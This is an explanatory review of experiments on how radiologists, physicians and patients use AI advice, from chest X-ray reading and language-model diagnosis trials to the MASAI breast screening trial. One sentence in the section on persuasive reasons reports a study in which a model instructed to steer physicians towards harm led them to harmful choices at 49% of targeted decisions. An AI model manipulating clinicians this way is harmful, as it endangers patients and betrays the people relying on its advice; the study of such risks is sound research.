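Experiments with planted errors measure how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but advice from accurate software can also fail to help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists predictions from an AI that read chest X-rays better than most of them. The radiologists moved their opinions towards the AI's but became no more accurate on average. The researchers then worked out how the radiologists had combined the AI's evidence with their own.

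### An experiment that varied the information

Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's health system. The researchers gave them either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

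The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each finding on a list. Radiologists could also have the patient's history, which can matter a good deal. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

For each finding, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Of the 227 radiologists, 159 read each patient once, with 15 patients in each condition. The Vietnamese group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers compare each radiologist's opinions of the same patient with and without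 the AI's advice.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, set the reference standard. They saw both the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average of their five probability estimates was above 50%.

### Advice did not help on average, but clinical history did

The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85 on these findings and did better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided opinion reached 0.88, so the radiologists' opinions contained useful information that was missing from the AI's predictions.

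Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability estimate and the specialists' verdict, which counts as 0% or 100%. When radiologists saw only the X-ray, their average error was 22.6 percentage points. Clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points. With the AI's predictions, it was 0.3 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Their average accuracy stayed about the same because gains on some X-rays cancelled losses on others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and hurt when it gave an intermediate probability. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt those who had been confident, usually rightly, that the finding was absent.

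The AI's ranking among radiologists depends on who sets the standard. Judged against the verdict of five specialists, the AI was at the 78th percentile. When the researchers instead used the average opinion of the other participants, it fell to the 43rd percentile if those participants had seen the patient's history and to the 48th if they had not. The claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists therefore depends on trusting the five specialists more than a larger group of ordinary radiologists. That is reasonable, but nobody knows which patients really had the disease. The finding that the AI's advice did not help is more robust, because advice slightly increased the average error under both alternative standards.

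The benefit of clinical history is less certain, because it disappeared when the participants who set the standard had not seen the history. History may still be useful, since radiologists could not score higher against that standard by using it. But the result leaves open whether history moved radiologists closer to the truth or only closer to other people who had read the same notes.

### How an ideal reader would use the prediction

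An ideal reader follows Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in *log-odds*. The odds of disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about +1, and 27% has about −1. Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

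log-odds after advice = own log-odds + update

The update depends on how much more often the AI gives this prediction when disease is present than when it is absent, *among patients who look the same to the radiologist*. If the radiologist could have guessed the AI's prediction from the image, the prediction adds no information and the update is zero.

Agarwal and colleagues allow real radiologists to depart from this rule in two ways. They may give the two sources of evidence the wrong weights:

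log-odds after advice = *d* × own log-odds + *b* × update

The ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1. *Automation neglect* means that *b* is smaller than *d*, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. Automation bias is the reverse. Radiologists may also update incorrectly by treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both come from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues call this "signal dependence neglect", but *double-counting* is a plainer name when the two sets of evidence overlap.

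### Two opinions of 40% that add up to 80%

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI also gives 40%, because of the same shadow.

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before anyone sees the X-ray | −2.20 | 10% |
| Radiologist's own opinion | −0.41 | 40% |
| AI's prediction | −0.41 | 40% |
| Radiologist after double-counting | +1.39 | 80% |
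| Ideal reader | −0.41 | 40% |

Taken alone, the AI's prediction is evidence of disease, because it raises the log-odds from −2.20 to −0.41, an update of +1.79. If the AI had independent evidence, such as a blood test, the radiologist would be right to add 1.79 to their own −0.41, which gives a probability of 80%. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow that the radiologist's 40% already takes into account, so the correct update is zero.

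Suppose the radiologist orders follow-up whenever they put the probability of illness above 50%, and that missing an illness and ordering unnecessary follow-up are equally serious errors. Of 100 patients like this one, 40 are ill. Without advice, the radiologist clears all 100 and makes 40 errors. With advice and double-counting, the radiologist sends all 100 for follow-up and makes 60 errors. The advice led to 20 more errors even though the AI's 40% probability was accurate.

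Automation neglect alone cannot do this. Suppose the AI does have new evidence, and an ideal reader would move from 40% to 70%. A radiologist who gives this update a quarter of its proper weight moves to about 48% and still clears the patient, as they would have without the AI. One who gives it half its weight moves to about 55% and orders follow-up, as the ideal reader would. A radiologist who underweights a correct update always ends up between their own estimate and the ideal one, so if the advice changes their decision, they make the same decision as the ideal reader. Neglect therefore reduces the benefit of the advice but does not make decisions worse on average.

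Agarwal and colleagues prove this for radiologists who give their own evidence full weight (*d* = 1). They also prove that overweighting can do harm even without double-counting, because the radiologist may cross the threshold when the ideal reader would not.

### Which mistakes the radiologists made

The researchers compared three versions of the model, and the one with double-counting fitted the radiologists' answers best. Its estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists both double-counted the AI's evidence and gave it much less weight than their own. In the example above, a radiologist with these weights would move from 40% to about 53% and still order the unnecessary follow-ups. This also explains how clinicians can give an AI too little weight overall and still make mistakes by following it, as they did in the planted-error experiments.

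The strongest evidence for double-counting comes from X-rays to which the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. On average, seeing the AI's prediction led radiologists to raise their own probabilities for these X-rays, while an ideal reader would have lowered them. The specialists found these conditions in only about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 40% seems high, but it may be a reason for a radiologist who has already seen the suspicious area to lower their estimate slightly.

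The researchers also grouped the readings by how the AI's advice should affect someone who double-counts. The table shows the change in average error in percentage points, so a negative number means the error fell.

| Expected effect on a reader who double-counts | Share of readings | Actual change | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helps | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Could help or hurt | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
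| Hurts | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The actual changes, weighted by their shares, come to about +0.2 points, which matches the flat average. An ideal reader would have cut the error by almost 8 points, or about a third. That probably overstates what better use of the AI could achieve, because the ideal-reader calculation also corrects radiologists who habitually state their own probabilities too high or too low.

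The same habit complicates the estimate of automation neglect. After Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for this habit, the weights became 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologist's own, which leaves hardly any neglect. The corrected model fitted the data less well overall, but double-counting still fitted better than the alternatives, so the evidence for double-counting is firmer than the evidence for neglect.

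Radiologists lowered their estimate of a finding's probability when the AI was confident that the finding was absent. This is inconsistent with the seemingly simpler explanation that fear of a recorded disagreement leads them to raise their estimate whenever the AI's is higher and to ignore the AI when its estimate is lower.

### Sending each X-ray to a radiologist or to the AI

If radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own evidence badly, a hospital might do better to have each X-ray read by either the AI or an unaided radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for sending each X-ray to the AI, to an unaided radiologist or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The policy could use only the AI's prediction to choose. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI nothing, and they varied the cost of missing a disease. They counted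 a false alarm as roughly half as bad as a miss, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' follow-up decisions.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy is to let the AI decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss grows, the policy involves radiologists in more cases, up to 51%. In most of those, the radiologist should *not* see the AI's prediction, so assisted radiologists would decide at most about a quarter of all cases. With ideal readers and a cost of $10,000 per miss, the AI would decide 21% of cases and assisted radiologists the other 79%.

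Assisted radiologists get so few cases because they are rarely the best of the three options. When the AI predicts with high confidence that a finding is absent, seeing the prediction improves the radiologist's answer, but the AI's own answer is better still. When the prediction is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, and seeing the prediction makes them worse. Seeing the prediction also made radiologists about 4% slower in this experiment.

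The policy with the fewest weighted errors would also save $4.90 of the $10 per patient spent when unaided radiologists read everything. A real hospital would probably save less, because the calculation treats one finding at a time. The AI may be sure that a patient's lungs are clear but unsure about the heart, and then a radiologist has to open the X-ray anyway. As with rule-out filters, radiologists may also read differently when they receive only selected cases. The policy was calculated from past readings, so a trial would have to test how much it saves and whether radiologists read differently under it.

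### Why experience predicts the benefit poorly

The weights *b* and *d* varied between radiologists even after the researchers allowed for chance. Advice improved the average performance of 48% of the radiologists, but we can't conclude from this figure alone that they differed, because chance would produce a similar split if advice had no effect on anyone.

It is hard to tell in advance which radiologists will benefit from AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues (2024), in a separate analysis of the same experiment, found that years in practice, specialism in chest imaging, earlier use of AI tools and unaided accuracy were all poor predictors of the AI's effect.

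Earlier studies may have been wrong to conclude that the weakest radiologists gain the most from AI. A radiologist who happens to do badly without the AI will probably do better next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, the weakest radiologists will seem to gain the most even if the AI helps everyone equally. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another.

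Their result is consistent with the finding that experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better. A radiologist who resists all suggestions also loses the benefit of the right ones, so the AI's net benefit can be the same as for a novice. Radiologists who have read X-rays for years without an AI may also have learned little about which of its predictions repeat what they have already seen.

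How well radiologists know their own limits may matter more. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists, this time counting right and wrong answers on 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. The paper also measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy. The gap is zero for someone who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time.

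Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose gap was one standard deviation smaller gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI. Among radiologists with similar gaps, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained about 0.7 points less. These differences are as large as the average gain. But the result for confidence is tentative, because it narrowly missed statistical significance when Martin weighted every radiologist equally and was clearly not significant with a more detailed measure of the gap.

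### Newer tools and longer practice

CheXpert dates from 2019, so a current system might help radiologists more. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes an experiment by Lemke and colleagues (2026), who tested four commercial tools at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read 1,861 X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Each radiologist read them once without AI and once with each tool, in sessions 14 days apart.

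None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For lung nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several radiologist-tool pairings did worse than the radiologist alone because of extra false alarms. Three of the five radiologists read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. Four felt more confident, which is worrying when accuracy stays the same.

Because the patients were consecutive, the test set was not enriched with disease. But the reference standard was the original clinical report, supplemented by CT when available, so some of the extra false alarms may have been real findings that the original radiologist missed.

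Agarwal and colleagues found a slight slowdown instead of a time saving. Their participants had to enter probabilities for many findings, which an AI cannot speed up much. They also received only numbers from the AI, with no mark on the image. A radiologist who cannot tell which shadow the AI responded to is unlikely to notice that they have already taken it into account.

Explanations could help with that, but they also carry a risk. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gave readers of chest images suggestions and reasons for them. Better reasons made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones. Expertise roughly doubled the odds of using the model's advice well, so experience may matter more when the AI gives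 reasons that a reader can judge.

If the AI could also read the patient's history, radiologists would have less evidence of their own to add, and the AI's evidence would overlap more with theirs.

The radiologists in the Agarwal experiment also had little time to learn how the AI performs. They read instructions, looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, and then assessed 50 or 60 patients. Longer use with feedback might teach them when a prediction adds information they don't already have, as the pooled experiments with feedback tentatively suggest. Ordinary use and stronger motivation don't seem to be enough, since about 60% of the participants had already used AI tools in radiology, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accurate answers made no detectable difference.

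## Physicians and patients using language models

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, every radiologist who saw the AI's prediction for an X-ray saw the same number. A large language model's output varies with the facts about the patient that the user types in and the question the user asks. The user also decides which parts of a long reply to use, and may leave out a correct suggestion. Suppose the user supplies the necessary facts nine times in ten, the model then names the right diagnosis nine times in ten, and the user adopts it nine times in ten. The model's right diagnosis then reaches the final answer 73% of the time. Researchers who paste a complete case into the model and score its reply measure only how often the model names the right diagnosis when given the necessary facts.

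### When the model sees only what the user writes

Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich studied the first step with brain scans. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that 12 readers each looked at 40 MRI scans, wrote down what they saw, and listed their three most likely diagnoses. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then suggested diagnoses based on the reader's description, and the reader could revise the list. The researchers also gave the descriptions to two other models.

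| Readers | Unaided | Three models, using these readers' descriptions | Readers with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 63.2–67.1% | 62.6% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 71.8–77.6% | 74.4% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 78.8–83.8% | 87.5% |

Everyone saw the same scans, but the models did much better with the neuroradiologists' descriptions, which independent experts rated as the most correct and complete. Residents without radiology training gained the most from GPT-4.1. The neuroradiologists scored higher with it than either they or the models did alone. This would be synergy, but their gain over working unaided was only about 7 of 160 readings and could be due to chance.

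The model in the bottom row worked from a neuroradiologist's description of the scan, so its accuracy is hard to call standalone performance. If a hospital replaced its neuroradiologists with the model, someone else would have to write the descriptions, and the model's accuracy would probably fall towards the figures in the upper rows.

### The GPT-4 trials

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 or with only conventional resources, such as search engines and medical reference sites (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with a median of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

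The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of 19 points. Physicians also earned points for listing plausible alternatives, giving findings for and against each one, and proposing next steps. A physician who reached the right answer but wrote little could score lower than a model that completed every part. GPT-4's 92% is based on just three runs through the six cases, and the interval for its lead over the unaided physicians extends from 2 to 30 points.

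The researchers had refined their own prompt before testing GPT-4 alone, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used the chatbot at most once. Poor prompting might explain why GPT-4's advantage did not carry over to the physicians who used it. They may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed good suggestions. Sánchez notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

In another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five cases instead of diagnosing them. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 did improve scores in this trial, by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), though physicians using it spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it, so the trial showed augmentation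 without synergy.

### Whether the physician or the AI should go first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the diagnostic cases and scoring system of the first trial but changed how physicians used the model. A facilitator showed the 70 participants how to paste in the whole case, which prevented incomplete descriptions. The researchers also instructed a customised GPT-4 to make its own assessment, compare it with the physician's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed.

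Some physicians consulted the AI from the start. Others first answered with conventional resources, then gave the AI their answers and revised them. The second group's first answers were the unaided baseline.

| | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's summary puts the AI's score at 90%. Either way, it comes from only 30 answers, and the difference from the assisted physicians was not statistically significant.)

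The assisted physicians did much better than those in the 2023 trial, although the unaided scores were nearly the same. This supports the view that how physicians use a model matters. But the AI-second group also had extra time to reconsider, and more physicians had experience with chatbots by the time of this trial, a year later.

Whether physicians saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own made no significant difference to the total score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Anchoring on an adviser is harmful only when the adviser is wrong, and this AI scored well above the unaided physicians. With a weaker model, physicians might do better to follow the advice to form an opinion before looking at the AI's.

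The AI was also susceptible to anchoring. In the AI-second group, it received the physician's answers together with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but in the transcripts its analysis did not appear to be independent of them. A second opinion influenced by the first is less able to correct it, and correlated errors limit what a human-AI team can gain. Software could prevent this by having the model answer before it receives the physician's opinion.

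All these trials used written cases that already contained the relevant facts. In a real consultation, the physician has to decide what to ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized experiment closer to that situation, in which an AI made suggestions while physicians talked to simulated patients. Some physicians showed signs of relying on the AI too much.

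### NOHARM: scoring advice by the harm it could do

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which the researchers revised substantially in July 2026, uses a much stronger model and a more demanding measure. The NOHARM test is based on 100 real requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. For these cases, the researchers compiled 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9.

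Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Errors are weighted 1 if mild, 8 if moderate and 24 if severe. Suppose a case has one appropriate action whose omission could cause severe harm, two that could cause moderate harm if omitted, and ten that could cause mild harm if omitted. The total weight is 24 + 16 + 10 = 50. A physician who recommends only the three most important actions covers 80% of the weight, while one who omits the most important action but recommends the other twelve covers only 52%.

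This covered share is called *recall*. *Precision* is the weighted share of the recommendations that were appropriate. The main score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a physician cannot get a good score by recommending everything or by making one safe suggestion.

Wu and colleagues first tested AI systems alone. Following the systems' recommendations directly would have created the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the systems' severe errors. Tools that search medical references before answering generally did better than general-purpose models. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports an F1 of 86.15% for the company's own tool, which ranked first.

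### What the physicians did with GPT-5.4

The randomized part of NOHARM involved 101 fully qualified physicians in general fields, mainly internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions, which gave 606 responses. In the first condition, they could search the internet and use medical references, but not AI. In the second, they could chat with GPT-5.4, the model that scored best at the time with the study's short prompt. In the third, they could use any resource, including other AI tools.

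Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, but they still scored below the leading models alone. This is again augmentation without synergy, now with a 2026 model and experienced physicians.

Some physicians did not use the AI even when they could. The main analysis groups responses by assigned condition, so it estimates the effect of a hospital giving its staff access to the AI, rather than the effect of everyone using it. The gap was larger when responses were grouped by actual AI use, but this comparison is less reliable because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or used it on different cases.

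Physicians who did use GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, based on transcripts of 222 cases handled by 72 physicians. Sending more messages was not associated with a higher score. The main loss occurred after these exchanges, when physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed.

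Wu and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each physician had kept their own plan and added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4. A simplified case with ten appropriate actions of equal weight shows how this can happen. Suppose four of the appropriate actions are on both lists:

| | Appropriate actions | Inappropriate actions | F1 |
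|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physician | 5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| AI | 7 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Both lists combined | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |

When a physician and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, the team has to choose one answer. A management plan can include suggestions from both, which makes synergy easier to achieve, but the combined list also includes the mistakes of both. If the physician had listed three inappropriate actions instead of one, the combined list would have scored 0.73, lower than the AI's score.

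The calculation shows that synergy was possible, but no physician in the study worked this way. The calculation also uses GPT-5.4's answers to the physicians' own questions. GPT-5.4 might have scored higher with the researchers' prompt, which asked for a complete plan, and the combined plans might then not have beaten it. A fair test would give physicians the model's full plan, have them strike out what they disagree with, and compare the edited plan with the original.

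Some of the omissions may also be less serious than they look. The AI system that graded the plans often counted an action as missing if the physician had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions by AI systems concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians may also have seen no need to write down. The specialists also rated only medical harm to the patient, not cost, so a long combined plan could score well even if it included more tests than a clinic would want to pay for.

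The second reader could also be another AI. When Wu and colleagues had one language model revise another's plan, the result was on average 2.6 points better than when a model revised its own. A hospital that keeps physicians in the process only to catch omissions would therefore have to compare them with a second AI as well as with no reviewer.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

A language model can also give reasons for its answer, and these can mislead. In a chest-imaging experiment published in August 2026 by Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, better reasons made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes the design. Ten readers interpreted images from 100 patients, first unaided and then with one of two models assigned at random. The model built on GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases,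 compared with 27% for the one that used GPT-4o.

When an incorrect suggestion came with better reasons, the odds that readers would accept it were 1.71 times as high. Readers who would otherwise have accepted it 30% of the time would then accept it about 42% of the time. Expertise cut the odds by almost half, which would lower the same 30% to about 19%. Readers who were confident in their own diagnosis were also somewhat harder to mislead.

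In this experiment, the odds that readers would handle a suggestion well were nearly four times as high when the model expressed high confidence, although experts relied on that confidence a little less. These ratios describe how readers treated individual suggestions, so they do not show whether readers helped by the better model beat its 76%.

RT Medical recommends that readers form their own diagnosis before consulting the model, because confidence in it was protective. Pesapane recommends the same. The Seoul experiment did not test consulting the model first.

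The danger is greater if a model is instructed to mislead. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), physicians made harmful choices at 49% of the targeted decisions when the model was instructed to steer them towards harm, compared with 2% when it was instructed to guide them correctly.

### Members of the public

Patients know less than physicians about what to tell a model and how to judge its reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home.

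When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use them. The gap was smaller for choosing the right care, which the models alone did 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%.

In the conversations, users often left out symptoms the model needed. When the model mentioned a relevant condition, usually among several others, many users didn't include it in their answers. Neither problem occurs in a test that gives the model the full scenario and grades its first reply.

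A developer who tests a health chatbot with another AI playing the patient could miss most of the loss that Bean and colleagues found, because an ordinary simulated patient may be much better than a real one at reporting the important symptoms. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam questions, presented either all at once or through a conversation with a simulated patient. Accuracy differed by at most six points between the two formats, and it fell markedly only when the simulated patients showed biased thinking.

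The people in that experiment were not ill themselves. Real patients know how they feel and have more reason to keep asking questions, which might improve their results, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The experiment also used older models. A newer model might ask better questions, but better performance on complete written cases would not show that it does.

### What results against doctors can support

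The most widely reported medical results still compare an AI with doctors instead of testing doctors who use it. Revell (October 2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step.

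Such a result can support letting the AI diagnose similar cases alone, if the test was fair to the physicians and someone gives the AI information as good as it had in the test. But general physicians often refer puzzling patients to a specialist. Where a specialist is available, the better comparison is with the specialist's eventual diagnosis and the time it takes to get it.

The 2023 trial of GPT-4 showed that a model's performance on its own is a poor guide to how much physicians would improve by using it. Brodeur drew a similar conclusion from a comparison between a language model and physicians at successive stages of emergency visits. The model did well at the start, when little was known about the patient, and the gap between it and the physicians narrowed as more information arrived. Brodeur told Digital Health Insights that the next studies should give physicians such models and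 measure whether the physicians make better decisions than with conventional resources.

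## Breast screening programmes that test the whole reading process

Most of the experiments described so far compared clinicians with and without an AI's advice on a fixed set of cases. A screening programme also has to decide how many people read each mammogram, what they see and in what order, and who settles disagreements. Researchers can test these choices together by sending some women's mammograms through the usual process and others through a process with AI, then counting the cancers found, the false alarms and the cancers missed. Such tests are particularly important in mammography because an earlier generation of software did well in small studies but less well than expected in ordinary use.

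### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked spots on a mammogram that might be cancer. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram first, then look at the marks and reconsider. The FDA approved the first system in 1998. In an early test published in 2001, Freer and Ulissey read 12,860 screening mammograms this way at a community breast centre in Texas. They found 41 cancers before looking at the marks and 8 more afterwards, a gain of almost 20%, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. In 2002, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms Medicare paid for.

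That early test could hardly have shown a loss in detection, because the assisted result included everything the radiologist had found unaided, plus anything the software's marks added. As in any sequential design, the test also credited the software with cancers that radiologists overlooked at first only because they knew they would have its help.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied everyday practice at 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. After adoption, specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, point out that detection of in situ cancers rose by 34%, possibly by chance, with no matching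 rise in invasive cancers. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some would never have made the woman ill.

The software was new to those radiologists and worked on film, so Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 read with CAD and 130,000 without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was nearly identical. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD. The study did not assign mammograms at random, so differences between the women may explain part of that gap. But a study of this size would probably have detected a true gain of 20%, like the one in the Texas test.

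### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, is the first randomized trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden. Half received the programme's standard double reading, in which the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. Either radiologist can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. A computer assigned the women to groups after their images were taken, so neither the women nor the staff taking the images knew who was in which group. The radiologists did know.

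In the other half, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 or higher, they read the images first without the software's marks and then with them. Humans made every recall decision, but the software flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

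Lång and colleagues report how this worked out among the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists | Marks shown | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 72.3 |

(The software failed to score the other 306 examinations, which went through the standard process.)

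The second radiologist's time therefore went to the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the detected cancers.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score in MASAI. They expected that radiologists would recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer was rare among the examinations they were reading, and would miss fewer cancers if they knew it was common. This shift in threshold was part of the process being tested in MASAI, whereas it was an unplanned effect in the laboratory experiment with three Swedish radiologists.

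### Detection, false alarms and workload

The researchers planned an early safety check after 80,000 women, because one reader might miss cancers that two would find. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 under double reading. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

The full trial confirmed the gain. Ciurescu and colleagues report detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), with no significant increase in false positives.

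The number of readings, including those at consensus meetings, fell by 44%. Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 examinations an hour, this would save 4.6 months of one radiologist's work over the first 80,000 women. They did not measure reading times, and radiologists may take longer over each examination when they have no second reader to rely on or have marks to check.

Detecting more cancers is only a benefit if the extra cancers would have caused harm. At the safety check, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, which raised the same worry as CAD had. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, however, interprets the full trial's results as a sign of real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a small invasive tumour may also grow too slowly to cause harm, so the type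 of cancer alone doesn't show whether detecting it is a benefit.

### Interval cancers

An *interval cancer* is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next scheduled screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Typically, a woman gets the all-clear and then notices a lump some months later.

The interval cancer rate is a better test of safety than the detection rate because it includes cancers that screening missed. Women who get an all-clear have no further tests, so nobody knows at the time which of them have cancer. A screening process could have a high detection rate because it finds many slow-growing tumours, yet miss more of the dangerous ones. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

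However, some interval cancers are not reading errors, because the tumour grew after the screening or was invisible on the mammogram. To separate these from errors, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and class each as truly negative, showing minimal signs, or a miss. In such studies, about 20–30% of the earlier mammograms show highly suspicious signs.

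Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published MASAI's result after two years of follow-up:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new process is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set this margin at 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with the AI process, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI process passed because the upper limit of 18% was just below the margin. This result makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely but does not establish a decrease.

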